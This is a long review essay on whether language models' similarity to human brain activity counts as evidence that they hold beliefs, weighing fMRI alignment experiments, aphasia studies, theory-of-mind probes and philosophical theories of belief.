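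They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets with probes, small classifiers trained to read specific information from a model's activations. For example, one probe might classify sentences by whether the subject is singular, and another by whether they contain a negation. A model "wins" a dataset if its probes do significantly better than the other model's. In the table, *p* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.

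| Model | Recordings | Brain-misaligned model against control | Areas with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Harry Potter | worse (*p* < 0.001) | syntax, semantics, morphology, reasoning, discourse |
| BERT | Radio stories | worse (*p* < 0.01) | syntax, semantics |
| GPT-2 | Harry Potter | worse, but not significantly (*p* = 0.055) | none |
| GPT-2 | Radio stories | inconsistent | none |
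| Llama 3.2 1B | Harry Potter | worse (*p* < 0.001) | syntax, semantics |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Radio stories | worse (*p* < 0.001) | syntax, morphology |

Performance dropped most often in syntax and semantics, but no single area shows a significant drop when all six rows are averaged. The result for GPT-2 on the radio stories is inconsistent because the training significantly lowered brain correspondence for only three participants. Win rates measure how often one model beats another, not by how much, so a model that lost on 150 datasets by half a percentage point each would look worse than one that lost on 50 datasets by ten points.

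Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain correspondence is necessary for linguistic competence, but their results support only the weaker conclusion that some of the information that predicts brain activity is also needed for linguistic tasks. This overlap is unsurprising if brain scores depend largely on word meanings, because a model that loses information about word meaning should do worse on tests of meaning.

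The control can't settle the matter either. Brain images in random order have no systematic relation to the text, so the reversal removes little language information from the control model but a good deal from the brain-misaligned model. A stricter control would remove an equal amount of language information chosen without brain data, such as the information that predicts the internal states of a translation system. If that did as much damage, the damage would come from losing language information in general, not from anything specific to the brain.

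Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the recordings better. These "brain-tuned" models beat the controls in all six settings. But only the controls had gone through gradient reversal, which may have contributed to the difference by harming them. The brain-tuned models also did significantly better than the original, untuned models in four of the six settings, but they had had extra training on the stories. Neither comparison isolates the contribution of the brain data. That would require a comparison with models tuned in the same way on shuffled recordings.

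Improving a model's abilities can also make it more similar to the brain. Aw and Toneva (2022) trained four models to summarize books in *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*. All four predicted brain activity better afterwards, although three had not become better at predicting words. Aw and Toneva attribute the improvement to deeper understanding, but this kind of training changes many things in a model at once.

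### Raising similarity with shuffled recordings and noise

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, included the missing control. He trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on the 627 sentences of Pereira2018. Besides predicting words, each model had to make its activations more similar to the fMRI responses. Rahbar measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which involves no regression. It asks whether two sets of data arrange the same sentences in the same way, so that sentences close together in one are also close together in the other:

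CKA(*H*, *B*) = ||*H*ᵀ*B*||² / (||*H*ᵀ*H*|| ||*B*ᵀ*B*||)

*H* has one row of activations per sentence, and *B* has the matching rows of brain data. Every column averages zero, and ||·|| is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Identical arrangements score 1. Two halves of the participants scored about 0.54 against each other, which serves as the ceiling.

Some models trained towards the real brain data and others towards the same data shuffled across sentences, or towards random numbers. Rahbar scored all of them against the real data and then tested their grammar on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which the model should find the grammatical sentence more probable. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, gave these results:

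| Trained towards | Similarity to the real fMRI data | Grammar (BLiMP) |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 0.095 | 74.1% |
| Real fMRI data | 0.337 | 74.5% |
| Shuffled fMRI data | 0.31 | 74.2% |
| Random numbers | 0.31 | 73.6% |

Similarity more than tripled and reached well over half of the ceiling, but the lower two rows show that random numbers achieved nearly the same. Only 0.028 of the final score depended on the real match between sentences and brains, compared with 0.068 and 0.064 in the two larger models. Random numbers probably did so well because all three targets have much the same shape. Each spreads the sentences over 128 dimensions, which leaves most pairs about equally far apart, so a model can move towards that shape without learning which sentences the brain treats as similar.

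CKA can also be high for two tables with no correspondence. Rahbar compared the real brain data with a shuffled copy and got a CKA of 0.204. This is close to *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of dimensions kept from the brain data (128) and *n* is the number of sentences (627). With 32, 64 and 256 dimensions, CKA was 0.051, 0.102 and 0.409, again within 1% of *k*/*n*.

The rule follows from simple geometry. On average, any 128 dimensions chosen in advance contain 128/627 of the variance of a random pattern across 627 sentences, so two unrelated tables with 128 dimensions each will overlap by about a fifth. The average overlap over random shuffles is exactly *k*/(*n* − 1) if all the dimensions have equal variance, and lower if a few dominate. Researchers usually choose *k* to keep most of the variance in their recordings, and that choice also sets the score that unrelated tables would get.

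However, a trained model should be compared with another model trained on shuffled data, so subtracting the 0.204 baseline from the model's 0.337 would be wrong. The baseline applies to two tables built in the same way, and a model's activations are not such a table. The model trained only on words scored 0.095, which is below the baseline.

Grammar did not improve significantly over training on words alone. The gain was 0.48 percentage points (before rounding), and Rahbar's statistical bounds put the true effect between −0.4 and +1.4 points. Making the similarity objective ten times as strong raised CKA to 0.38, again with no gain in grammar. All four trained versions scored below the original model's 76.9%.

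Rahbar computed the similarity scores on the same sentences he had trained on. He argues that the comparison between conditions still holds because he scored every condition in the same way, but this is only partly true. Only the model trained on the real data was scored against the same arrangement it had been trained on. Some of the extra 0.028 may therefore be memory of these 627 sentences, and nobody knows whether any of it would appear on new ones. So the experiment is good evidence that a raised similarity score can mean very little, but weaker evidence about what a real increase in brain correspondence would do, because it may not have produced one.

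### Steering a model with signals from people who reason

Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used brain regions involved in deduction, which largely lie outside the language network. Ten people in a scanner and ten language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters judged the same 70 short arguments. One argument was that all blons are pink, all pink things are young, and Ken is a blon, so Ken is pink. Others were about who is faster or taller than whom.

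The models' brain scores in the reasoning regions averaged about 76% of the ceiling. Xiao and colleagues, like Schrimpf and colleagues, calculate the score by dividing a correlation by a ceiling. The ceiling here is 0.257, so the prediction explains only about 4% of the total variance. Much of the score also comes from telling the two kinds of argument apart. Within one kind, the score fell to about 27% of the ceiling.

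To steer a model, the researchers fitted a regression *W* to predict one person's brain responses *y* from the model's activations *x*. For an argument that the model had got wrong and the person right, they calculated which small change in *x* would make *Wx* more similar to *y*, and moved the activations in that direction. They repeated this for up to 200 steps, checking the model's answer every five steps and stopping once it was correct. In six models, the brain responses of at least one of the ten people corrected every wrong answer. Replacing the brain data with random signals corrected far fewer answers when only small changes were allowed.

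The perfect success rate is less impressive than it looks. There are only two possible answers, so any push that changes a wrong answer corrects it, and a problem counts as a success if any one person's signals correct it. A single person's signals corrected between 52% and 86% of the errors. When Xiao and colleagues steered the models on arguments the models had already got right, up to 37.6% of the answers became wrong, so the brain signals do not simply push the models towards the right answer.

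Their tests on new arguments are more convincing. An average of the successful directions improved four of the six models on new problems. The researchers also trained all ten models on the correct answers, with and without an additional objective to increase the similarity between *Wx* and *y* on problems the model had got wrong. Adding the brain signals improved results by 2.2 percentage points on average, and by between 0.5 and 6.4 points for individual models. The largest gain was 13.2 points, for Mistral 7B on a type of argument absent from the training data, but that figure compares the best of five runs with the brain signals to the best of five without them.

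Random signals also helped in Xiao and colleagues' study, which agrees with Rahbar's finding that much of the effect of such an objective has nothing to do with the brain. However, the real recordings helped more than the random signals did.

It is less clear what the brain recordings added. People answered by pressing one of two buttons, and the chosen regions include parts of the precentral gyrus, which helps control movement, so the recordings may contain the person's answer. That answer was correct in every case used for steering. Xiao and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing the brain data with coded correct answers, which did no better than random signals, so the answer alone probably doesn't explain the gain. The recordings could still reflect how hard a problem was or what kind of argument it contained, and such information can help a model without making it reason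 as people do.

The training also did not clearly make the models more brain-like, since their ordinary brain scores rose in some cases and fell in others. The training objective leaves out the regression's constant term and covers only problems the model had got wrong, so a model can meet it without predicting brain activity better overall.

Short, Basart and Erisken (2026), in *Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, report a smaller effect of the same kind. They guided a model's attention with electrical recordings from the scalps of people who were reading, which improved the model's reading comprehension by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. Shuffled recordings did not produce the gain.

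### Why the results differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether brain correspondence helps a model, but they changed different things.

| Study | What happened to brain correspondence | Main control | Effect on abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin and Toneva (brain-misaligned models) | Fell on held-out text | Brain images in random order | Probes found less linguistic information |
| Rahbar | Rose on the training sentences, nearly as much with noise | Shuffled data, random numbers | No gain in grammar |
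| Xiao and colleagues | No consistent change | Random signals, coded answers | Better deduction |

Of the three studies, only Merlin and Toneva's clearly changed brain correspondence on text that the models had not trained on. Removing information is also a different test from adding it. A model trained on billions of words has a lot of information to lose, but it already has most of what a noisy recording of 627 sentences could add about English. The models had more room to improve at deduction, because Xiao and colleagues trained them on problems that the models had got wrong and people had got right.

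The tests of ability also differ. BLiMP measures which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. Probes measure what a separate classifier can extract from the model's activations, which may include information the model never uses. This difference could explain why Merlin and Toneva's brain-tuned models did better on some grammatical tasks while Rahbar's models showed no gain in grammar, but so could the differences in data and controls.

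### Useful information is not yet belief

Suppose a future study raised a model's brain score on new text, and the model then outperformed models trained on shuffled recordings and improved at a wide range of abilities. This would show that some of the information the model shares with the brain is useful to the model, which a correlation alone cannot show. It would also answer the objection that brain scores reflect only by-products the model doesn't use. But it would not show that the model processes this information as the brain does.

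It would show even less about belief. A state is a belief only if the system uses it, but a system also uses plenty of information that it doesn't believe in any ordinary sense. A model needs the information that "keys" is plural to continue "the keys" with "are" instead of "is", but it doesn't need to take anything about any keys to be true. Even correct reasoning isn't enough to show belief. The people in the scanner worked out that Ken is pink if he is a blon and all blons are pink, without having to believe that there are any blons.

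## Does the predicted brain activity have anything to do with belief?

The argument from brain scores to beliefs also depends on its fourth step, that whatever models and brains share is part of what makes a human state a belief. Most brain scores come from the language network. If people can lose the use of that network and still have beliefs, even a perfect score there would be weak evidence of belief.

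### Thinking without the language network

People with severe aphasia can lose much of their vocabulary and grammar and still think well. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases of patients who could solve mathematical problems, reason about causes, find their way around and work out what another person believed. Patients could also make judgments about objects and events. This ability is probably the closest to belief, because such judgments depend on what a person takes to be true of the world. The researchers who studied these patients checked that they had lost words and grammar, not just the ability to perceive speech.

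Brain imaging shows a similar division. The language network does not respond strongly to non-linguistic tasks that require thought. Mathematics, logic and unfamiliar problems engage the "multiple demand network", which responds to many kinds of demanding task but not to language. Theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, engages a third network. That network doesn't respond to language as such, or to demanding tasks unrelated to other people.

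If patients keep their beliefs when the language network largely fails, the network's processing is probably not what makes those states beliefs. The damage is severe but not total, so what remains of the network may still contribute. The patients also learned language before their injury, and they must have acquired many of their beliefs by listening and reading. Fedorenko and colleagues limit their conclusion to mature brains and describe the evidence on language's role in development as complex and controversial. But a person could need language to acquire a belief without needing it to hold the belief, just as someone who learned the date of a treaty from a book can still believe it after the book is gone.

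None of this shows that language models lack beliefs. The human brain handles language, reasoning and theory of mind in separate networks, but a transformer may do all three in the same layers. Kyle Mahowald and colleagues (2024), who introduced the distinction between formal and functional competence, warn only against inferring one from the other. Mahowald told The New York Times (2024) that fluent text "may or may not have coherent underlying thought". Even Goldstein and colleagues, who argue that brains and models share computational principles, concluded that linguistic competence is "insufficient to capture thinking". They added that the models of the time could not think. That may not hold for later models, but their conclusion about linguistic competence doesn't depend on how capable models are.

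### Objections to a sharp division

Some neuroscientists reject the idea of a separate language network. *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain* (2025), a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues' review of that network, argues that assigning functions to fixed regions does not adequately explain how the brain produces behaviour. *The extended language network*, which uses scans of 772 people, partly supports both sides. Many areas outside the core network respond to language, including parts of the hippocampus and the cerebellum, but most of them respond more to language than to a demanding non-linguistic task. *Explaining what?* argues that each position is both right and wrong, depending on how researchers define language and what they want to explain.

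Researchers dispute where the brain processes language and thought, and the answer could strengthen or weaken the case for attributing beliefs to models. If language and thought overlap in the brain, a model's score for predicting activity in a language area may partly reflect thought. But if language processing extends well beyond the core language network, a model that predicts activity elsewhere may still be predicting only language processing.

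Another objection is that language does more than communicate thoughts. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. The patients are a serious problem for this view, unless the kind of language that creates thoughts can survive the loss of words and grammar. The philosopher Guy Dove argues more modestly in The New York Times that people can think without language, but that language can enhance thought, as when someone thinks about democracy by rehearsing conversations about it. Dove is probably right, and the patients are no evidence against his claim. But a person who rehearses both sides of an argument puts into words many claims they don't believe. Even if language helps to produce thoughts, something else must determine which ones the person accepts.

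### Brain scores follow grammar more closely than knowledge

If the language network handled knowledge and reasoning, models should predict its activity better as they improve at both. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this at 34 points in the training of eight Pythia models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five sets of brain recordings and held out whole topics or stretches of story for testing. They took the same number of units from each model, choosing those that responded most selectively to sentences, so that large models wouldn't score higher just because they had more units to use in the regression.

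Brain scores stayed near their untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, rose sharply until about 8 billion, and then levelled off. Performance on two grammar tests, BLiMP and SyntaxGym, also levelled off early, while performance on six tests of world knowledge and social, physical and commonsense reasoning kept improving. Across training, grammar results predicted brain scores significantly better than knowledge and reasoning results. Untrained models also fit this pattern, since they scored slightly above chance on grammar and at chance on the other tests.

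Any two measures that level off early will track each other, so the correlation doesn't show that grammar produces the brain scores. Models probably also learn the meanings of common words early, and Kauf and colleagues found that content words contribute much more to brain scores than word order does. Brain scores also began to rise before the grammar results did, though AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that tests that score answers only as right or wrong may miss gradual progress.

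The check on another model, SmolLM2-360M, adds little evidence. Between 250 billion and 4 trillion training tokens, the model's average functional score rose only from 0.52 to 0.57, while its brain score moved between 0.47 and 0.54 with no clear trend.

In *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs’ Representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) found that a model's prediction score in the left hemisphere minus its score in the right follows grammar more closely. Language depends mainly on the left hemisphere, but small early models predicted both hemispheres about equally well. As a larger model trains, its predictions improve more on the left. They tracked this difference through the training of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, using averaged recordings from 49 English speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince*.

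The difference grew abruptly after around 10 billion tokens of training, around the same point that the model learned to prefer grammatical sentences and began to write well-formed text. Its scores in arithmetic, school science and commonsense reasoning did not follow the same pattern. Two Pythia models showed similar patterns for grammar and arithmetic.

The most convincing evidence comes from recordings of 28 French and 35 Chinese speakers. OLMo-2 was trained mostly on English, and it learned French and Chinese grammar later and more slowly than English grammar. The left-right difference also appeared later and more slowly in those languages. The difference therefore depends on how well the model has learned each language, not just on how long it has trained. Subtracting one hemisphere's prediction score from the other's also removes anything the model predicts equally well in both, which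 may include much of the effect of word rate.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier warn against concluding that only syntax matters, and cite Kauf and colleagues' result on content words. The difference between the hemispheres also kept growing slightly while the model improved at reasoning. But in both studies, most of the change came well before the models had acquired much of their knowledge or reasoning ability. If having beliefs requires knowing things about the world and reasoning with them, scores in the language network are a poor guide to whether a model has beliefs.

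There is little suitable data for studying other networks. According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, the texts in public datasets don't reliably engage the networks for reasoning and theory of mind, so responses there vary too much from person to person. Many experiments that do engage the reasoning network record only average responses to conditions such as hard and easy arithmetic, whereas fitting an encoding model requires a response to each item. The study that steered models with signals from people judging short arguments had such responses, but to only 70 arguments. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect that, once suitable recordings exist, models' scores at predicting activity in the reasoning network will track their functional competence.

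### Sally's belief and Tom's

A well-known test of theory of mind illustrates a problem that better recordings would not solve. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she comes back?

Suppose Tom has watched all this. He represents Sally as believing that the marble is in the basket, but he himself believes that it is in the box. Representing Sally's belief lets him predict where she will look, but if he wants the marble, he acts on his own belief and opens the box.

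Tom could be in either state without the other. If he had arrived late and seen the marble in the box, he would have a belief about the marble but none about Sally. If someone had told him only that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, he could represent her belief without having a view on where it is.

People use the theory-of-mind network to think about other people's beliefs. A model that predicted the network's activity perfectly might well represent other people's beliefs, but that would not show that it has beliefs of its own. The language network and the multiple demand network are not specific to having beliefs either, since people can understand a sentence or follow an argument without accepting it.

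A brain comparison relevant to belief would have to distinguish people who accept a statement from people who understand it but reject it. Encoding models are badly suited to this because their features come from the text and are the same for every reader. Only the weights fitted to each person could capture the difference, and averaging recordings across people before fitting, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier did, removes most of that difference.

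### Brain responses that a model misses

Some studies look for responses related to social understanding. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, asked where GPT-2 XL predicts brain activity poorly. They used MEG recordings of eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter and of one person listening to six true stories told on stage. They trained and tested their encoding models on separate, contiguous blocks of the data.

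For the Harry Potter chapter, Zhou and colleagues compared the 100 sentences where GPT-2 XL's predictions of brain activity had the largest errors with 100 where its predictions were good. They had GPT-3 propose descriptions of the difference, such as "have a high level of emotional intensity", and had another language model check each description on new sentences. Most of the leading descriptions were about emotions, conflict or body language, and one was about characters interacting with their surroundings. They concluded that GPT-2 XL lacks social and emotional understanding and physical common sense.

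The list doesn't fully fit that conclusion. Complex grammar tied with emotional intensity for the highest rating. For the spoken stories, only one of the ten leading descriptions was statistically significant, and it was about fiction or exaggeration.

Zhou and colleagues then trained copies of GPT-2 XL on multiple-choice questions, either about people's feelings or about everyday physical tasks. Both copies predicted the brain better than the original at most sensors for much of the first 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. The copy trained on feelings improved most on words that human raters had marked as social, and the copy trained on physical tasks improved most on words they had marked as physical, but each of these differences lasted only about 75 milliseconds. Neither copy got better at predicting the next word, so a general improvement in language modelling doesn't explain the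 result.

The extra training may have supplied missing knowledge, as Zhou and colleagues suggest. But an exciting scene also affects the reader, so a model might accurately represent that Harry is frightened and still fail to predict the brain activity of someone whose own attention has sharpened. On either explanation, the study concerns how a model represents characters in a story. It could be relevant to whether the model represents Sally's state of mind, though feelings and conflict are only loosely related to false beliefs. It can't show whether the model itself believes anything about the marble.

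### Models told to think about people

In *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, Sourati, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) tried to bring out such information in newer models. They made "experts" in six domains: sensory, spatial, numerical, reasoning, social and abstract. They trained some experts further on text from their domain and gave others only an instruction. The instruction for the social domain was to focus on "emotions, intentions, beliefs, desires" and similar matters.

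The researchers then matched each domain with a brain region. For the social region, they took the places that appear most reliably in brain-imaging studies that use terms such as "social", "theory of mind" or "face". If the experts' specialisms matter, the social expert should have a larger advantage in the social region than the other five experts do.

The researchers ranked the six experts by this advantage, measured against the rest of the brain. A matching expert would rank 3.5 on average by chance. If the matching experts ranked 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4 in their regions, their mean rank would be 2.5, giving a "displacement" of 3.5 − 2.5 = +1.

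Three base models, two ways of making experts and three fMRI datasets gave 18 combinations. Displacement was positive in all 18 and statistically significant in 12. The table pools the 62 participants. "Gain" is the matching expert's correlation with brain activity minus the average correlation for the other experts.

| Base model | Displacement, instruction only | Gain | Displacement, extra training | Gain |
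|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +0.49 | 0.0014 | +0.34 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.17 | 0.0007 | +0.37 | 0.0008 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.26 | 0.0007 | +0.36 | 0.0008 |

The gains are tiny, partly because six versions of one model make nearly the same predictions everywhere. The positive displacement in all 18 combinations is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Sourati and colleagues reported the layer and training settings that gave the best result for each combination, and choosing the best result pushes displacement up. To measure this effect, they matched experts to regions at random and chose the settings in the same way. Displacement averaged +0.31 for the random matches and +0.55 for the real ones. More than half of the average displacement could therefore come from the choice of settings, but the rest is very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.0002).

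Controls support the view that the domains matter. Models trained on pirate English or text with reversed words changed far more than the experts did, but their changes did not favour the matching regions. In seven of nine comparisons, experts given instructions also did better than models given only a list of words from the domain.

The social expert was among the more successful experts. On the two story datasets, it ranked about one place above chance in its region, however the researchers had made it. So models trained on text carry some information related to brain areas outside the language network, and an instruction is enough to make that information more prominent. Zhou and colleagues may therefore have got their result because the model was older, or because the information was in the model but not prominent. The effect would not have shown up in a score averaged over the whole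 brain, because specialising a model barely changed that score.

The effect is harder to connect with beliefs. The social region covers much more than theory of mind, including areas that respond to faces. If the social expert did well because it tracked what characters believe, its advantage should be largest when the story is about people. But when the researchers scored each region only on moments that matched its domain, using instructed Llama 3 and one dataset, displacement did not rise.

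At most, then, the study suggests that models represent social information, possibly including what Sally believes, somewhat as these regions do. Telling a model to focus on beliefs directs it to the beliefs of the people in the text, but doesn't give the model its own belief about where the marble is.

### Finding Sally's belief inside a model

Jamali, Williams and Cai (2023) looked for false beliefs more directly, by comparing units in language models with single neurons in the human brain. According to Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, they found units in the models' deeper layers that paralleled human neurons and whose activity was closely related to performance on theory-of-mind tasks.

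Of these brain comparisons, this one comes closest to belief because its tasks concern what someone believes. But it could support only the claim that models and people both have units that help to represent Sally's belief. Even if they do, the two systems might work out her belief in different ways. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, point out that children learn theory of mind partly through shared attention, pretend play and conversation, whereas models learn it almost entirely from text and need vastly more of it than children do.

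Probes can test for such representations without brain data, but the stories must include some in which Sally doesn't see Anne move the marble, so that her belief differs from its actual location. If she always watched the move, her belief would always match the location, and a probe could predict both from the same signal.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on two models with 7 billion parameters, Mistral and DeepSeek. According to van Duijn and colleagues, separate probes could decode what the main character believed and what was true in the story. The researchers then pushed the models' activations in the directions the probes had found. This changed the models' answers to theory-of-mind questions, including types of questions the probes had not been trained on, which is good evidence that the models use the information.

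However, the representation of other people's beliefs is fragile. Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that it improved with model size and instruction tuning but shifted with changes in wording that shouldn't matter. The representation of the facts was much more stable.

Answers to false-belief questions can be fragile too. When a story resembles the classic test but the character has seen the object move, a model may answer as if the character had missed it. Models also don't always act on what they can state about another person's mind. Van Duijn and colleagues propose an experiment using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players must keep track of what others know. The experimenters would change a represented belief while a model plays, to see whether its moves change. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no one who has tried this.

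Zhu and colleagues' second finding, that a model represents where the object really is, doesn't show that the model has a belief of its own. The probe detects where the marble is according to the story, and a model could follow the story without believing it. Van Duijn and colleagues go further than the result when they interpret it roughly as a belief, describing the model as appreciating that the character's belief differs from its own as an all-knowing reader. If this kind of representation were enough for belief, very small models would have beliefs too, because Nguyen reports that even Pythia-70m, with 70 million parameters, represents the facts of these stories accurately.

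Tom's belief is more than a record of the story because he relies on it when he looks for the marble. A closer parallel would be an AI agent that needs a file and searches the folder that it represents as containing the file, even after a user mentions that a colleague thinks the file is elsewhere.

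## On which theories of belief does similarity to the brain count as evidence?

An AI agent needs a file and opens the folder that it represents as containing the file. Whether it believes the file is there depends on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about. Some think only the agent's behaviour matters, including what it would do in other situations. Others require particular states inside the agent, so for them a comparison with the brain might be informative.

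### Interpretationism

Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is the best way to explain its behaviour. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026), a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. (This Goldstein is a philosopher, not the neuroscientist who led the podcast study.) For example, if an agent wants a file and opens the folder called "Invoices", it believes the file is in that folder, because opening the folder makes sense only if the file is there.

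According to Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Dennett thought that attributing beliefs works because it picks out "real patterns" in behaviour that a purely physical description would miss. He therefore did not regard beliefs as a convenient fiction. He applied the term broadly, even to a chess computer, because you can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and has beliefs about how to do so.

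In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”* (2025), Schwitzgebel imagines an object made of solid balsa wood that always behaves exactly like a person who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous. No such object could exist, but if it did, an interpretationist would have to say that it holds this opinion, even though it would have no activations to compare with a brain's.

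For an interpretationist, then, a brain score could at most be a hint about how a model would behave in untested situations. Such a hint might be useful for an animal that is hard to test, but a language model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon. Once researchers know how the model behaves, the brain score adds no further evidence about what it believes.

On this view, language models don't automatically have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe coding agents as having beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's request, since these agents make plans, run tests and try again when something fails. But users set the agents' goals, many agents keep no memory between sessions, and a small change in wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea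 that models have beliefs. One possible reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the varied behaviour serves a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user. On either reply, the evidence for beliefs would have to come from behaviour.

### Superficialism

Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert just means being disposed to act, feel and think as extraverts do, whatever in the brain produces those dispositions. Likewise, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying them. Anyone with enough of these dispositions has the belief. His version of superficialism includes conscious experiences and the tendency to draw conclusions from what one believes, as well as outward behaviour.

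He supports this view with two imaginary cases. In the first, an alien's internal architecture is as different from ours as possible, but it recoils from an advertisement for plaid dungarees and has all the other dispositions of someone who finds them hideous. In the second, a creature's architecture is as similar to ours as possible, but it has none of these dispositions. Most people would say that the alien finds the dungarees hideous and the creature does not. The second case is a problem for any argument from brain scores, because the creature is as brain-like as possible and still lacks the belief.

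Schwitzgebel also argues that this is the concept of belief people need. You want to know what a friend thinks of plaid dungarees so that you can choose a birthday present she would like. Suppose another friend acts, feels and reasons just as she does, but has a different internal architecture. If "belief" applied only to the first friend, people would need a new word for what the two have in common, and they would use it more often than "belief".

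Critics object that a scientific account of belief should describe its underlying mechanism. He replies that this would produce a science of belief in humans or mammals, which couldn't settle whether other kinds of system believe anything. This is a good reply if the question is about belief in general, but it doesn't show that human belief has no distinctive mechanism.

Consciousness could make a system's architecture relevant again. Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without conscious experience would at best be an in-between case of a believer, and some researchers think that only living things can be conscious. Anyone who accepts both views has a reason to ask how similar a model is to a living brain. A brain score does little to answer that, because a model could carry the same information about a story as a reader does without experiencing anything.

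He expects disagreement about machine consciousness to last, so he proposes the term "belief*" for belief without any commitment to consciousness. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it:

- consistently says so when asked;
- relies on the claim when it is relevant to something else;
- rarely denies the claim or says that it doesn't know;
- draws the obvious conclusions from it;
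- keeps doing all this unless it receives new evidence.

None of these conditions concerns the brain. In early 2025 he judged that models came close enough to meeting them for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but not in general.

### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. On this view, the agent believes that its file is in "Invoices" if something inside it represents the file as being there and leads it to open that folder. What happens inside a model therefore matters to whether it has beliefs. But a representationalist first has to explain how a pattern of numbers can be about a file, or anything else.

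Goldstein and Levinstein consider several accounts of what gives a state its content, and argue that language models satisfy each one. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists didn't include the rules or describe the board.

*Informational accounts* require a state to carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. Li and colleagues trained probes to tell from Othello-GPT's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. A brain score is also evidence that activations carry information, but it is less direct than a probe, which researchers can train to look for a particular fact. The score shows that a model and a brain share some information, but not what that information is.

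*Causal accounts* also require the state to affect what the system does. A probe might be able to decode the board from the activations even if Othello-GPT never used that information. To rule this out, the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Ordinary encoding models don't include this kind of test. Merlin and Toneva came closer by removing information that predicted brain activity, but their experiment didn't show what that information was about.

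Some causal accounts also require a link between the state and the thing it represents. A photograph of an identical twin shows her and not her sister, although it looks equally like both, because she was in front of the camera. One objection to attributing beliefs to language models is that a system trained only on text has never encountered a cat. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and this text shapes the model's activations. On these accounts, similarity to a brain can't replace this link, just as looking like the sister doesn't make the photograph one of her.

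According to *structural accounts*, a system represents a domain when the relations among its states mirror the relations among the things in that domain, as the distances between towns on a map mirror the distances on the ground. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that language models trained only on text arrange colour words in a way that partly matches people's judgements of how similar the colours are.

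Brain similarity can contribute more on this account than on the other three. If a model and a brain mirror the same part of the world, they should resemble each other. But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that matching structures are easy to find. A match gives a state content only if the system's success depends on the match. Rahbar's experiment shows how easily a match can arise. Training a model towards random numbers made it almost as similar to the brain data as training it on the real recordings did.

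*Teleological accounts* hold that a state's content depends on what the state was selected to do. This helps explain how a representation can be wrong. If evolution gave a frog a brain state for detecting flies, the frog makes a mistake when a bee triggers it. In a language model, the selection happens during training.

It is unclear whether training on next-word prediction can give a model's states the function of tracking the world. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Butlin (2021) that it doesn't seem suited to this. Mollo and Millière reply that further training on human preferences can do so, because it favours accurate answers. If they are right, this further training matters a great deal to what a model represents. But instruction tuning, a related kind of training, hardly changes brain scores, so brain scores may be insensitive to what gives a model's states their content.

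A state can have content without being a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether these representations guide behaviour stably enough to count as beliefs. They expect representationalists to make progress on this question because researchers can inspect and alter everything inside a model. This access also makes brain scores at best indirect evidence on the representationalist view. The scores may suggest that a model represents something worth investigating, but researchers can test what it represents, and what the representation does, in the model itself.

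### An argument from similar networks

Teoharie (2026), in *Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?*, uses similarity to the brain as evidence about a model's grasp of the world. Teoharie defines a world model as a representation that preserves the structure of things in the world and helps a system behave successfully. The main argument starts from the free energy principle, the theory that living things persist by keeping their sensory input predictable. Teoharie infers from this that systems which behave alike in similar environments probably have similar world models. Because language models talk about the world much as people do, Teoharie concludes that they have probably acquired part of the human world model from human text.

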